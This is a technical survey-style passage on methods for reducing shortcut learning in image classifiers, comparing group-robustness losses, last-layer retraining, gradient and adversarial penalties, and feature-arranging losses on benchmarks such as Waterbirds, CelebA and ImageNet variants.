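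The penalty also fails when a network memorises its training images, a weakness it shares with group DRO. If every training image has an output margin of 6, the slope is about −0.015 in each environment, and its square is about 0.0002. Any network that fits all its training images confidently will therefore have almost no penalty, whichever features it uses.

### Guessing the groups from a first network's mistakes

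Three well-known methods train without group labels. They assume that an ordinary network learns the shortcut first, so the images it misclassifies are mostly those that contradict the shortcut.

*Learning from Failure* (Nam and colleagues, 2020) trains two networks side by side. The first has a loss that pays less attention than cross-entropy to images it finds difficult, which encourages it to settle on an easy cue. The second network's loss on each image is multiplied by

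weight = first network's loss ÷ (first network's loss + second network's loss)

If the first network's loss on an image is 3.0 and the second's is 1.0, the image's weight is 0.75, whereas losses of 0.05 and 0.45 give a weight of 0.1. The second network's training therefore gives more weight to images on which the first network has a relatively high loss.

*Just Train Twice* (Liu and colleagues, 2021) trains a network briefly, then trains a new one with the training images the first misclassified repeated many times. Both networks use ordinary cross-entropy. *Correct-n-Contrast* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the first network's prediction for each image as a guess at the shortcut. Its loss pulls together the features of images with the same label but different predictions, and pushes apart the features of images with different labels but the same prediction. For example, a waterbird on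 land should end up near a waterbird on water and far from a landbird on land.

How well the mistakes identify the minority group depends on how closely the first network follows the shortcut. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, give a formula for this. Suppose the shortcut agrees with the label in a share ρ of the images, and the first network's answer departs from the shortcut in a share ε of every group. Then

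minority share of the mistakes = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) ÷ [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

When ρ is 95%, as in Waterbirds, 72% of the mistakes are in the minority group if ε is 2%, but only 32% are if ε is 10%. If ε is 50%, the share is 5%, the same as in the whole training set, so knowing that an example was misclassified doesn't help predict its group.

The assumption can fail in several ways. If the first network trains for too long, it memorises the minority images and makes almost no mistakes. If some labels are wrong, as in CelebA, the mistakes will include mislabelled images, and giving those extra weight trains the second network on wrong answers. The formula also fits CelebA poorly because gender alone is a weak guide to hair colour there.

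Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested whether difficult images are the ones that contradict the shortcut. They ranked training images by several measures of difficulty and scored each ranking by average precision, which is high when the contradicting images come near the top. Two measures based on the network's errors and uncertainty did substantially better than chance on all five datasets highlighted in the paper. A third measure, which counted how often the network learned an image and then forgot it, scored 23.9% on Waterbirds, where chance would give 4.7%, but only 35.9% on MetaShift, where chance would give 30.4%. Difficulty therefore helps identify images that contradict the shortcut, but how much it helps varies a lot between datasets.

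### Retraining only the last layer

A new loss for the whole network may be unnecessary if standard training already produces good features and only weights them badly. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network in the standard way, then retrained only its last layer on a set with equal numbers of images from every group. Delzer and Bender (2026) report in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that a balanced set a quarter the size of the training set was enough to match methods such as Group DRO.

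In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) used the same procedure to compare the features learned with different losses. They trained networks with standard cross-entropy and with losses designed for group robustness, then gave each network a new last layer trained on data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. The features from standard training did about as well as those from the group-robustness losses, and architecture and pretraining made more difference than the choice of loss. On these benchmarks, the specialised losses seem mainly to change how much weight the last layer gives to each feature, as the whitening experiments on Waterbirds also suggested.

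A still simpler approach is to balance the training images, either by sampling every group equally often or by discarding images until all the groups are the same size. Discarding would leave 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA. Even so, Idrissi and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that such methods did about as well as the specialised losses of the time. They also took less time to train and added no new settings.

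### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Garg and colleagues list each method's worst-group accuracy and the group labels it uses. ExMap, one of the methods without group labels, infers the groups by clustering heat maps of the image regions that influenced a trained network's predictions. Garg and colleagues' own method, neural classification trees, adds separate output branches for images that are easy and hard for the network, so it changes the architecture as well as the loss.

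| Method | Images with group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 63.3% | 40.3% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | Validation | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 92.1% | 86.9% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| ExMap | None | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| Neural classification trees | None | 88.0% | 86.1% |

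Most of these figures come from earlier papers with different tuning, so gaps of a few points mean little. The two methods without group labels do well partly because of the Waterbirds validation set. Each kind of bird appears in it equally often on land and water, unlike in a set split off at random from the training data, so even plain validation accuracy favours networks that ignore the background.

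Zheng and colleagues compared methods without using group labels to train networks or choose settings. They retrained networks on half of the validation images and chose between the resulting networks by accuracy on the worst class. Last-layer retraining normally needs group labels, so they balanced classes instead of groups. The third column is for CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays grouped by combinations of diagnosis, race and gender.

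| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 80.3% | 45.6% | 22.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 40.6% | 60.4% |
| Last-layer retraining, balanced by class | 90.3% | 72.2% | 72.7% |
| ShortcutProbe | 90.8% | 83.4% | 75.0% |

Just Train Twice did worse than standard training on CelebA but much better on the X-rays. Last-layer retraining without group labels did nearly as well on Waterbirds as it did with them, probably because the Waterbirds validation images are already balanced. It scored 72.2% on CelebA, which isn't balanced in this way.

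ShortcutProbe, the researchers' own method, also retrains only the last layer. It first looks for features shared by images that the network puts in the same class but that belong to different classes, since these features may be shortcuts. It then minimises the loss on the images divided by the loss on the shared features, so that those features stop predicting the label. Compared with balancing by class, this added 11 points on CelebA but only 0.5 on Waterbirds and 2.3 on the X-rays. Both methods drew on the same images, so this comparison tests the loss better than most, although ShortcutProbe had more settings to tune.

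All these comparisons used hundreds or thousands of images. Delzer and Bender used much less data, as might be available for a rare disease. In most of their tests, the 800 training images included only 8 from each minority group, and the 200 validation images included only 2. They trained ResNet-18 networks from random weights, then tried to correct them with five methods. The nine test cases covered artificial squares, faces, tissue samples and ovarian follicles. Averaging their worst-group accuracies over the nine cases gives the following results, where methods that needed group labels used the true ones.

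| Method | Average worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 22% |
| Last-layer retraining | 36% |
| P-ClArC: remove the shortcut's direction from the features | 48% |
| Group DRO | 48% |
| RR-ClArC: penalise sensitivity to the shortcut's direction | 61% |
| CFKD: add altered images, labelled by a teacher | 63% |

Delzer and Bender's experiments put last-layer retraining at a disadvantage. Its inventors recommend retraining on new images, but Delzer and Bender used images that the network had already seen, to avoid giving the method extra data. In most cases the network already classified all 32 of these images correctly, so there was almost no loss left to reduce. On the follicles, where retraining used 372 images and the network initially classified 82% of them correctly, worst-group accuracy rose from 48% to 71%.

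Group DRO could adjust every layer, which may also have helped because these networks had no pretrained features. This would fit the finding by Izmailov and colleagues that pretraining strongly affects feature quality. However, the benefit was uneven, and Group DRO improved worst-group accuracy by only 1 to 2 points on blond hair with the usual gender shortcut.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) had the highest average, but it drew on an unusual source of information, a teacher. CFKD generates altered images that change the network's answer, and the teacher decides whether the true class has also changed. In practice the teacher would be a human expert, but in these experiments it was a second network trained on balanced data, which had learned a good deal about how to solve the task without the shortcut.

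Delzer and Bender also tried to infer the group labels by clustering heat maps, much as ExMap does. This worked well for a bright or dark background but failed completely for gender in the blond-hair task, where the images often clustered by background colour instead. On one version of the tissue data, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 42% to 76% with the true group labels but lowered it to 39% with the inferred ones.

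Choosing between trained networks was just as difficult, because accuracy on two validation images is a poor estimate of accuracy on a whole group. A network that classifies 30% of a minority group correctly has a 9% chance of getting both images right. Among 20 such networks with independent errors, there is an 85% chance that at least one gets both right. A large search over settings can therefore select a network that did well on those two images by chance.

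### What the loss adds to the labels

Sagawa and colleagues ran the most useful comparison for separating the effect of the loss from the effect of having group labels. They trained networks with ordinary cross-entropy but sampled every group equally often, which uses the same group labels as Group DRO. They gave all three methods the same choices of weight decay and stopping point, and selected each network by its worst-group accuracy on validation images.

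| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.7% | 47.8% |
| Cross-entropy with equal sampling of groups | 88.0% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% |

Equal sampling accounts for 88% of Group DRO's gain on Waterbirds and 86% on CelebA. The remaining 3 to 6 points may come from the loss, but Group DRO also had the group-size adjustment to tune, and these differences are only about 1.5 to 2 times their standard errors. The loss can matter more on other tasks. On a language task about whether one sentence contradicts another, equal sampling scored 64.8%, slightly below standard training, while Group DRO reached 77.7%. This may be because some groups are harder to fit than others, which fixed weights cannot take into account.

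Even the standard training in this table benefited from group labels, because its settings were chosen using them. Idrissi and colleagues concluded that group labels matter more for choosing settings than for training itself. The margin-control trials on CelebA are consistent with this conclusion, because cross-entropy also did much better there when its settings were chosen using group labels.

A method that uses "no group labels in training" may still rely on them to choose its settings. On CelebA, Just Train Twice scored 81.1% when group labels guided its settings and 40.6% in the trial by Zheng and colleagues, where they did not. The two trials also used different training images, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. Still, an engineer who does not know the shortcut is in a situation closer to the second trial.

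## Experiments with losses that penalise sensitivity or arrange the features

Two families of losses act directly on a network's geometry. One penalises scores that change too quickly as the image changes, and the other rewards the network for giving each class its own region of feature space. Neither needs group labels, so an engineer could use them without knowing the shortcut. It is less clear whether they reduce shortcut learning, because most researchers tested them on noise, movement or adversarial examples and did not check which cues the networks used.

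### Penalties for known transformations

Simard, Victorri and colleagues (1991), in *Tangent Prop*, trained networks to respond in a prescribed way to distortions that the engineer chooses, such as shifts, rotations and changes of scale. For a classifier, the prescribed response is usually no change at all. With cross-entropy as the basic loss and rotation as the distortion, tangent propagation minimises

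loss = cross-entropy + μ × (rate at which the score changes with the angle)²

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. The rate comes from two lists of numbers. One is the tangent vector, which records how fast each pixel changes as the image starts to turn. The other is the gradient, which records how fast the score changes with each pixel. Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives the rate. Suppose a turn brightens one pixel by 0.2 per degree and darkens another by 0.1, and the score rises by 3 per unit of brightness at the first pixel and by 1 at the second. The score then rises by 0.2 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.5 per degree, and with μ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.025.

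Simard and colleagues reported that the method reduced learning time and the amount of training data needed. But the penalty measures the score's rate of change only at the original angle. If the score after a turn of θ degrees is 2 − 0.01θ², its rate of change at zero degrees is zero, so there is no penalty. The score still falls to 1 at 10 degrees, and the classifier's answer changes just past 14 degrees, well within the 30 degrees that Engstrom and colleagues tested.

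This is an advantage for some tasks. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9. A digit classifier should therefore ignore small rotations but not large ones.

The same property can leave a shortcut in place. In the star-and-moon experiment, a network could score anything near the top right corner as a star. If that score stays constant under small shifts within the corner, a tangent penalty for shifts is zero, even though the network uses only position.

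A consistency penalty can cover larger movements because it compares the network's outputs on an image with its outputs on a moved copy:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × difference between the two outputs

In 2019, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml applied this kind of penalty to copies that the network handled badly. Adding it to existing training methods cut the error rate on CIFAR-10 images under worst-case shifts and rotations by about a fifth, so an error rate of 30% would fall to 24%.

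### Penalties on every direction at once

The Jacobian of a network is the table of rates at which each score changes with each pixel. A penalty on the sum of its squared entries discourages the scores from changing steeply in any direction, including directions that nobody anticipated. By the approximation given earlier, if the gap between two scores stays the same, halving its steepness doubles the input margin.

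Penalising the gradient of the loss, which has only one entry per pixel, takes less computation. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. For a small ε, the worst change shifts every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, so the loss rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. With three pixels whose gradients are 2, −1 and 3, and an ε of 0.01, the rise is about 0.06.

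Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, added this quantity to cross-entropy:

loss = 0.8 × cross-entropy + 1.2 × ε × (sum of the absolute gradients)

They set ε to 4/255 of the brightness range, converted to the network's input units. They took a vision transformer with standard ImageNet training and trained one copy further with this penalty and another with adversarial training. They measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that does not rely on gradients alone.

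| Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Changes up to 1/255 | Up to 2/255 | Up to 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 |

The gradient penalty reached 92% of adversarial training's accuracy under the largest changes to the images, using 63% of the computing time and no adversarial images. This is a large effect for a method that changes only the loss. It lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 6.4 points, almost as much as adversarial training did.

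The result also depended on the architecture. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried the penalty on a ResNet-50 with ReLUs, accuracy on unaltered images fell sharply and robustness barely improved. After they replaced the ReLUs with a smooth function, the penalty worked about as well as adversarial training. Gradient descent can reduce the penalty only by using information about how the gradient itself varies, and a ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 instead of varying smoothly. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues think this explains why earlier gradient penalties did poorly on ImageNet. However, *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) reported results competitive with adversarial training, from ImageNet models that took 33 hours to train on four consumer graphics cards.

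An image can have a small loss gradient and still be close to the decision boundary. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as the output margin grows, so a network can reduce the penalty by becoming very confident, even if its scores still change sharply with the input. Something like this seems to have happened in the standard ResNet-50 that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured. The sum of its absolute gradients averaged about 3,000 over 10,000 images. A ten-step gradient attack failed on about 25 of these images, where the average was 0.03, but AutoAttack fooled the network on all of them.

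Curvature penalties address a different gap, shown in the rotation example, where the score starts flat and then bends downwards. In *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa* (2019), Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised the difference between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a nearby point. They reported robustness comparable to that of adversarial training. As with the gradient penalty, the experiments tested small pixel changes, not shortcuts.

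### Adversarial training and TRADES

Adversarial training searches for the worst permitted change instead of estimating its effect from the gradient:

minimise, over the weights, the average of [maximum over changes δ within the limit of cross-entropy(image + δ)]

*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) describes the two usual ways to approximate the inner maximum. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, which changes every pixel by the full amount allowed in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, the attack used in the spectral decoupling experiments, takes many smaller steps. One-step training takes much less computation, but the network sometimes learns to resist only the one-step attack and loses its robustness to stronger ones.

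TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, separates accuracy from steadiness:

loss = cross-entropy on the original image + β × maximum over δ of the divergence between the two sets of probabilities

The divergence is zero when the network gives the same probabilities for the original and altered images. TRADES is therefore a consistency penalty, computed on the worst altered image that a search can find. A larger β gives consistency more weight relative to accuracy.

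You and Lee derive a related loss. They prove that the cross-entropy on an altered image is never more than

cross-entropy on the original + (its gradient with respect to the logits) · (change in the logits) + ¼ × (squared length of that change)

If two logits are tied and an attack moves each one unit in the wrong direction, the cross-entropy on the altered image is 2.13 and the bound is 2.19. Training on the bound explicitly penalises the change in the logits, and You and Lee found that it made several one-step methods more robust without much extra training time.

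This robustness comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard with published results for standard training. The table gives the average loss of accuracy on unaltered images only for models whose exact architecture also had a published standard result. The other averages cover every model in the row.

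| Images and permitted change | Average accuracy, unaltered | Average accuracy under AutoAttack | Cost in ordinary accuracy | Most robust model: unaltered / under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points | 93.6% / 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points | 95.5% / 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points | 75.1% / 44.8% |
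| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 78.8% / 62.1% |

These drops in accuracy only roughly measure the effect of the training loss, because the published models also differ in training recipe and sometimes in training data. The vision transformers that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared give a cleaner estimate for ImageNet, a drop of 7 points. Part of the score of the most robust model in each row also comes from a method that adjusts the features after training. Bunzel's comparison dates from July 2026, but the newest model on the leaderboard is from 2024.

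### Whether adversarial training reduces shortcuts

Early evidence suggested that adversarial training leads networks to use better cues. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Zhang and Zhu tested networks on images with altered textures or shuffled pieces. They concluded that adversarially trained networks relied less on texture and more on shape than standard ones. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the gradients of robust models tend to follow the edges in an image, whereas those of standard models look like noise. When they trained a network to concentrate its gradients on edges, without penalising the size of the gradients, it became significantly more robust.

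However, backgrounds have edges too, and a network can rely on both an object's outline and its background. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training often increases reliance on backgrounds.

Their explanation starts with a linear model trained on squared error. Some of its inputs are stable features, which determine the target apart from a little noise, and others are shortcuts that are merely correlated with the stable features. If the inputs follow bell curves, the average loss under the worst attack of size ε is

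0.36 × E + (0.80 × √E + ε × size of the weights)²

where *E* is the ordinary average squared error. The right measure of size depends on the attack. If the attacker has a limit on the Euclidean length of the change, it is the Euclidean length of the weights. If the attacker may change every input by up to ε, it is the sum of the absolute weights.

If a stable feature and a shortcut always have the same value in training, the model can use either, or half of each, and make the same predictions on the training data. The table shows how far an attack of size 1 can move the score.

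| Weights (stable feature, shortcut) | Limit on Euclidean length | Limit on each input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0 and 0.33, with a shortcut three times as large | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Under the Euclidean limit, using both features forces the attacker to divide the change between them, so adversarial training favours some use of the shortcut. Under a limit on each input, the attacker can alter the shortcut without changing the stable feature any less, so using the shortcut brings no benefit unless it is larger in scale than the stable feature. Using a shortcut that is not perfectly reliable also raises *E*, which counts against any reduction in the attack's effect. In simulations with two stable features and three shortcuts, Moayeri and colleagues found that reliance on the shortcuts grew with ε under the Euclidean limit, but under the limit on each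 input it grew only after they had enlarged the shortcuts.

This resembles the theory of Puli and colleagues, in which max-margin training favours a large shortcut because it needs only a small weight. A bird's background may be a large feature in this sense, since turning water into forest changes the image much more than blurring the shape of a beak.

Moayeri and colleagues tested the prediction on photographs with 20 ImageNet models, one for every combination of two ResNet sizes, two kinds of limit and five values of ε. They measured how much accuracy on ImageNet-9 fell when the background was replaced with a misleading one. The drop was larger than for standard training in nine of the ten models trained with the Euclidean limit, but in only five of the ten trained with a limit on each pixel. For a ResNet-50 with the largest Euclidean limit, accuracy fell by 18.9% of its original value,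 compared with 9.7% for the standard network.

They also trained new last layers on Waterbirds and compared accuracy on matching and conflicting backgrounds. All ten models with the Euclidean limit had a larger accuracy gap than their standard counterparts, as did six of the ten with the limit on each pixel.

A general loss of accuracy may explain part of this. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified only 56% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, against 76% for the standard one. A network that has lost the fine details of birds must rely mostly on the background. If so, adversarial training weakened the stable features as much as it strengthened the shortcut, though users would still see more errors on unusual backgrounds.

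On ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed in people's homes, adversarially trained models lost more accuracy than their ImageNet scores would suggest. This did not happen on images with added noise or blur. Moayeri and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the unfamiliar backgrounds, but ObjectNet also shows objects at unusual rotations and from unusual viewpoints, so geometric brittleness could be part of the cause.

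The theory does not explain every result either. In some larger networks, training with a limit on each pixel seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds compared with standard training, whereas the theory predicts that reliance should stay the same or increase.

In another experiment, Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 pictures a slight red or green tint that was correlated with the class. They attacked standard networks on test images with the same correlation. Accuracy under attack was higher when the tint was a more reliable guide to the class. A network can therefore score well under attack while relying heavily on a shortcut, as long as the test images contain it.

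Modas (2022) argues in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* that deep networks tend to ignore features that do not help separate the classes, and that adversarial training makes networks robust by exploiting this tendency. This could help explain both the gains and the failures. A shortcut does help separate the classes in the training images, so there is no reason to expect this mechanism to remove it. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites later work on ImageNet which found that reliance on spurious features depends more on a model's training data than on how it is trained.

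### Penalising only the suspected shortcuts

If uniform penalties do not separate shortcuts from stable features, a penalty could target the directions that look like shortcuts. *Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) proposes SITAR, which does this without shortcut labels, on the assumption that the features most strongly correlated with the label are the shortcuts.

SITAR first passes each image through a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses the image into a short list of numbers and learns to reconstruct the image from them. An extra penalty encourages each number to describe a separate property, such as colour or slant. For each number *j*, the method computes *v*ⱼ, the absolute correlation between that number and the label. It then adds random noise in proportion:

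noisy number = original number + α × *v*ⱼ × random draw from a bell curve

The classifier has to predict the label from the noisy numbers. A consistency penalty also discourages its logits from changing when the noise is added:

loss = autoencoder's loss + cross-entropy on the noisy numbers + λ × (change in the logits)²

Pal and colleagues show that, for small amounts of noise, this is equivalent to a Jacobian and curvature penalty that weights each direction by *v*ⱼ². A number with a correlation of 0.7 therefore gets 49 times the penalty of one with a correlation of 0.1. They use a smooth activation function because the curvature term would vanish with ReLUs.

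The method worked very well on coloured digits. The table shows accuracy on test images in which the link between colour and label is reversed. A network using only the digit could get at most about 75% right, as in the original Colored MNIST.

| Colour agrees with label in training | Standard training | SITAR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| 70% | 66.7% | 70.2% |
| 90% | 27.3% | 71.5% |
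| 100% | 0.0% | 70.3% |

The result in the last row is striking because no training image contradicted the shortcut. Methods that give extra weight to images that contradict it, like *Just Train Twice*, also scored 0% there. Adding equal noise to every number did not help, so the benefit came from targeting particular numbers.

But the dataset favours SITAR's assumption. When colour agrees with the label 90% of the time and the digit 75%, their correlations with the label are 0.8 and 0.5. Colour stands out because the experimenters corrupted the labels, and with correct labels the digit would be the better predictor. The method would then single out colour only if the autoencoder spread the digit's shape over several numbers, which may often happen because shape is more complicated than colour. In a medical image, though, one number might describe a tumour's size and correlate strongly with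 the diagnosis. SITAR would penalise that number most, even though tumour size is the right cue.

Pal and colleagues also tested the method without a shortcut, using images in which colour carried no information. Accuracy on images like those in training was 68.8%, compared with 74.4% for standard training. They call the drop modest and point out that the classifier keeps access to every number. But the drop is almost a quarter of the standard network's gain over random guessing, which suggests that the penalty also suppresses useful features when there is no shortcut.

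The method also fails if the autoencoder does not separate the properties. With a weak separation penalty, accuracy on the reversed digits fell to about 10%. SITAR works less well on photographs, whose properties are harder to separate than those of digits. When Pal and colleagues removed all the minority images from the training sets, SITAR raised worst-group accuracy from 27.5% to 58.9% on blond hair in CelebA, but only from 23.9% to 31.0% on Waterbirds. Guessing would score 50% on this two-class task, so the classifier still relied mainly on the background.

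With a pretrained network and the usual training images, SITAR reached 87.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 72.6% for standard training and 86.7% for *Just Train Twice*. However, Pal and colleagues chose between these models by worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires group labels. SITAR also changes the model as well as the loss, because the classifier still uses the autoencoder's compressed numbers after training.

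### Losses that group images by class

Feature-arranging losses leave the pixels alone and act on the features in a late layer. Centre loss, which Wen and colleagues introduced for face recognition in 2016, keeps a running average of each class's features and penalises the distance from it:

loss = cross-entropy + (λ/2) × (distance from the features to their class centre)²

This produces compact clusters. The penalty does not push the clusters apart, which is left to cross-entropy.

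Angular-margin losses such as ArcFace (Deng and colleagues, 2019) compare directions instead of distances. They scale all features and last-layer weight vectors to the same length, so that each logit depends only on the angle between them. During training, they add a fixed margin to the angle for the correct class:

correct logit = *s* × cos(angle + margin), other logits = *s* × cos(angle)

where *s* is a constant. Suppose an image's features lie 40 degrees from the correct class and 60 degrees from a rival. The answer is right, since cos 40° = 0.77 is more than cos 60° = 0.50. With a margin of 29 degrees, the correct class gets only cos 69° = 0.36, so the loss treats the image as misclassified until its features move closer to the correct direction. The result is a set of narrow cones with gaps between them.

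Supervised contrastive loss, from Khosla and colleagues (2020), compares images with one another. If *z* is an image's list of features, scaled to length 1, the loss is the average over all other images *p* of the same class in the batch of

−log[e^(*z* · *z*ₚ/τ) ÷ sum over all other images *a* of e^(*z* · *z*ₐ/τ)]

The product *z* · *z*ₚ is 1 when the features point the same way, and τ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Minimising the loss pulls the features of images in the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. The engineer then trains an ordinary classifier on the features.

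None of these formulas depends on why two images have similar features. In about 90% of the pairs of waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set, both birds are on water, so a network can bring most pairs together by responding to the water. The remaining pairs encourage the network to use features of the bird itself, but they are few, and the network can also bring them together by memorising the waterbirds on land. *Correct-n-Contrast* addresses this by pairing images that have the same label but probably different shortcuts.

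### Giving each class its own features

With centre loss and the contrastive losses, the engineer does not decide which features will represent which class. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, fix this in advance by dividing the features into equal blocks, one per class. With 512 features and 100 classes, each class gets five, and the 12 left over belong to none. The loss penalises activity outside the correct block:

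loss = cross-entropy + λ × average of the squared features outside the correct class's block

For example, with two classes and two features per class, an image of the first class might have features 3, 2, 0.5 and 0.1. The penalty depends only on the last two features, and is (0.5² + 0.1²) ÷ 2 = 0.13. The classes end up at right angles, while images of the same class can still differ in their own class's features.

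Samanta and colleagues mainly tested this geometry with wrong labels. They trained a ResNet-18 with each method, then kept its features fixed and trained a new last layer. One of these methods, SimCLR, is contrastive and learns features without labels by matching altered copies of the same picture. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| | Cross-entropy | Centre loss | SimCLR | CCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
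| CIFAR-100, no label noise | 74.5% | 75.4% | 75.7% | 75.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 90% label noise | 52.7% | 69.7% | 72.3% | 74.2% |
| ImageNet-100, no label noise | 77.6% | 78.3% | 79.8% | 80.6% |
| ImageNet-100, 90% label noise | 69.1% | 74.1% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

CCAR lost very little accuracy even at 90% label noise. But the description of the training suggests that the wrong labels may have affected only the new last layer, after the network had learned its features from correct labels. In that case, the features already contained each class in a separate block, and a few correct labels would be enough to match each block to its class. Learning good features from mostly wrong labels would be a much harder test.

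CCAR was also more accurate than cross-entropy on images with random noise and under one-step attacks, but about equally accurate under a 20-step attack. Samanta and colleagues suggest that their loss does not flatten the network enough to resist repeated steps. The advantage under one-step attacks is weak evidence of a wider input margin, because a single step can miss a nearby boundary.

The paper also proves a guarantee. If an image's features lie entirely within the correct block, and each class's last-layer weights lie within that class's own block, then the answer cannot change as long as the change δ has a length below

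minimum over rival classes of [score of the correct class ÷ distance between the two weight vectors]

Here δ is a change to the features, not to the image. Suppose the limit on δ is 2. If changing an image by 0.01 can move its features by 5, the guarantee does not cover even that small change. To cover images, it would also need a limit on how fast the features change with the pixels. A Jacobian penalty is meant to reduce that rate, but CCAR does not control it. The result under the 20-step attack is consistent with this limitation.

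Samanta and colleagues suggest that CCAR filters out spurious correlations, based on images that strongly activate particular features. They did not test it on a dataset with a known shortcut, and the formula gives little reason to expect this effect. If every cow in the training set stands on grass, a network can detect the grass, activate only the block for cows and incur no penalty.

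## Natural-image comparisons of losses, training data and architectures

New losses have produced their largest gains on datasets with one known shortcut, such as a pasted background or a coloured digit. Nobody has listed the shortcuts in ordinary photographs, so researchers usually can't group the photographs by shortcut and compare accuracy between groups. Instead, they train networks on ImageNet and test them on images that were altered or collected differently. If a loss makes a network rely more on stable features, its accuracy should fall less on these images.

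### The test sets

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, describe six widely used tests:

- ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs, which researchers gathered by repeating the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. The shift comes from small differences in how people collected and selected the pictures.
- ImageNet-C contains ImageNet test pictures with added noise, blur, fog, snow or compression, at several levels of severity.
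- ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 classes, so an object's texture is often wrong for its class.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes, which lack colour and most texture.
- ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs from 200 classes that a ResNet-50 misclassified.
- ObjectNet, the collection of household objects mentioned earlier, shares 113 classes with ImageNet and varies the background, rotation and viewpoint.

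ObjectNet is the benchmark most relevant to both shortcuts and geometric brittleness. ImageNet-A scores are hard to interpret because networks less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance, while among better networks each extra point of ImageNet accuracy comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. A big improvement on ImageNet-A may only mean that a network makes different mistakes from ResNet-50.

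### Effective robustness

A network that is better at recognising objects in general will usually do better on all these tests, whatever cues it uses. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each network with the accuracy that its ordinary ImageNet score predicts:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − β(accuracy on the ordinary test)

The function β is a trend fitted to networks with standard training. The fit is a straight line through their accuracies after each accuracy *p* is converted to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

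In an invented example, the trend predicts that networks with accuracies of 60%, 75% and 80% on the ordinary test will score 47%, 63% and 69% on the shifted test.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Effective robustness | Change in shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 75% | 63% | 0 points | |
| Loss A | 80% | 70% | +1 point | +7 points |
| Loss B | 60% | 52% | +5 points | −11 points |

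Loss A gains seven points, but any network with 80% ordinary accuracy would gain six of them. Loss B has higher effective robustness but is not practical to use. Taori and colleagues call the last column relative robustness, and they look for a gain in both effective and relative robustness.

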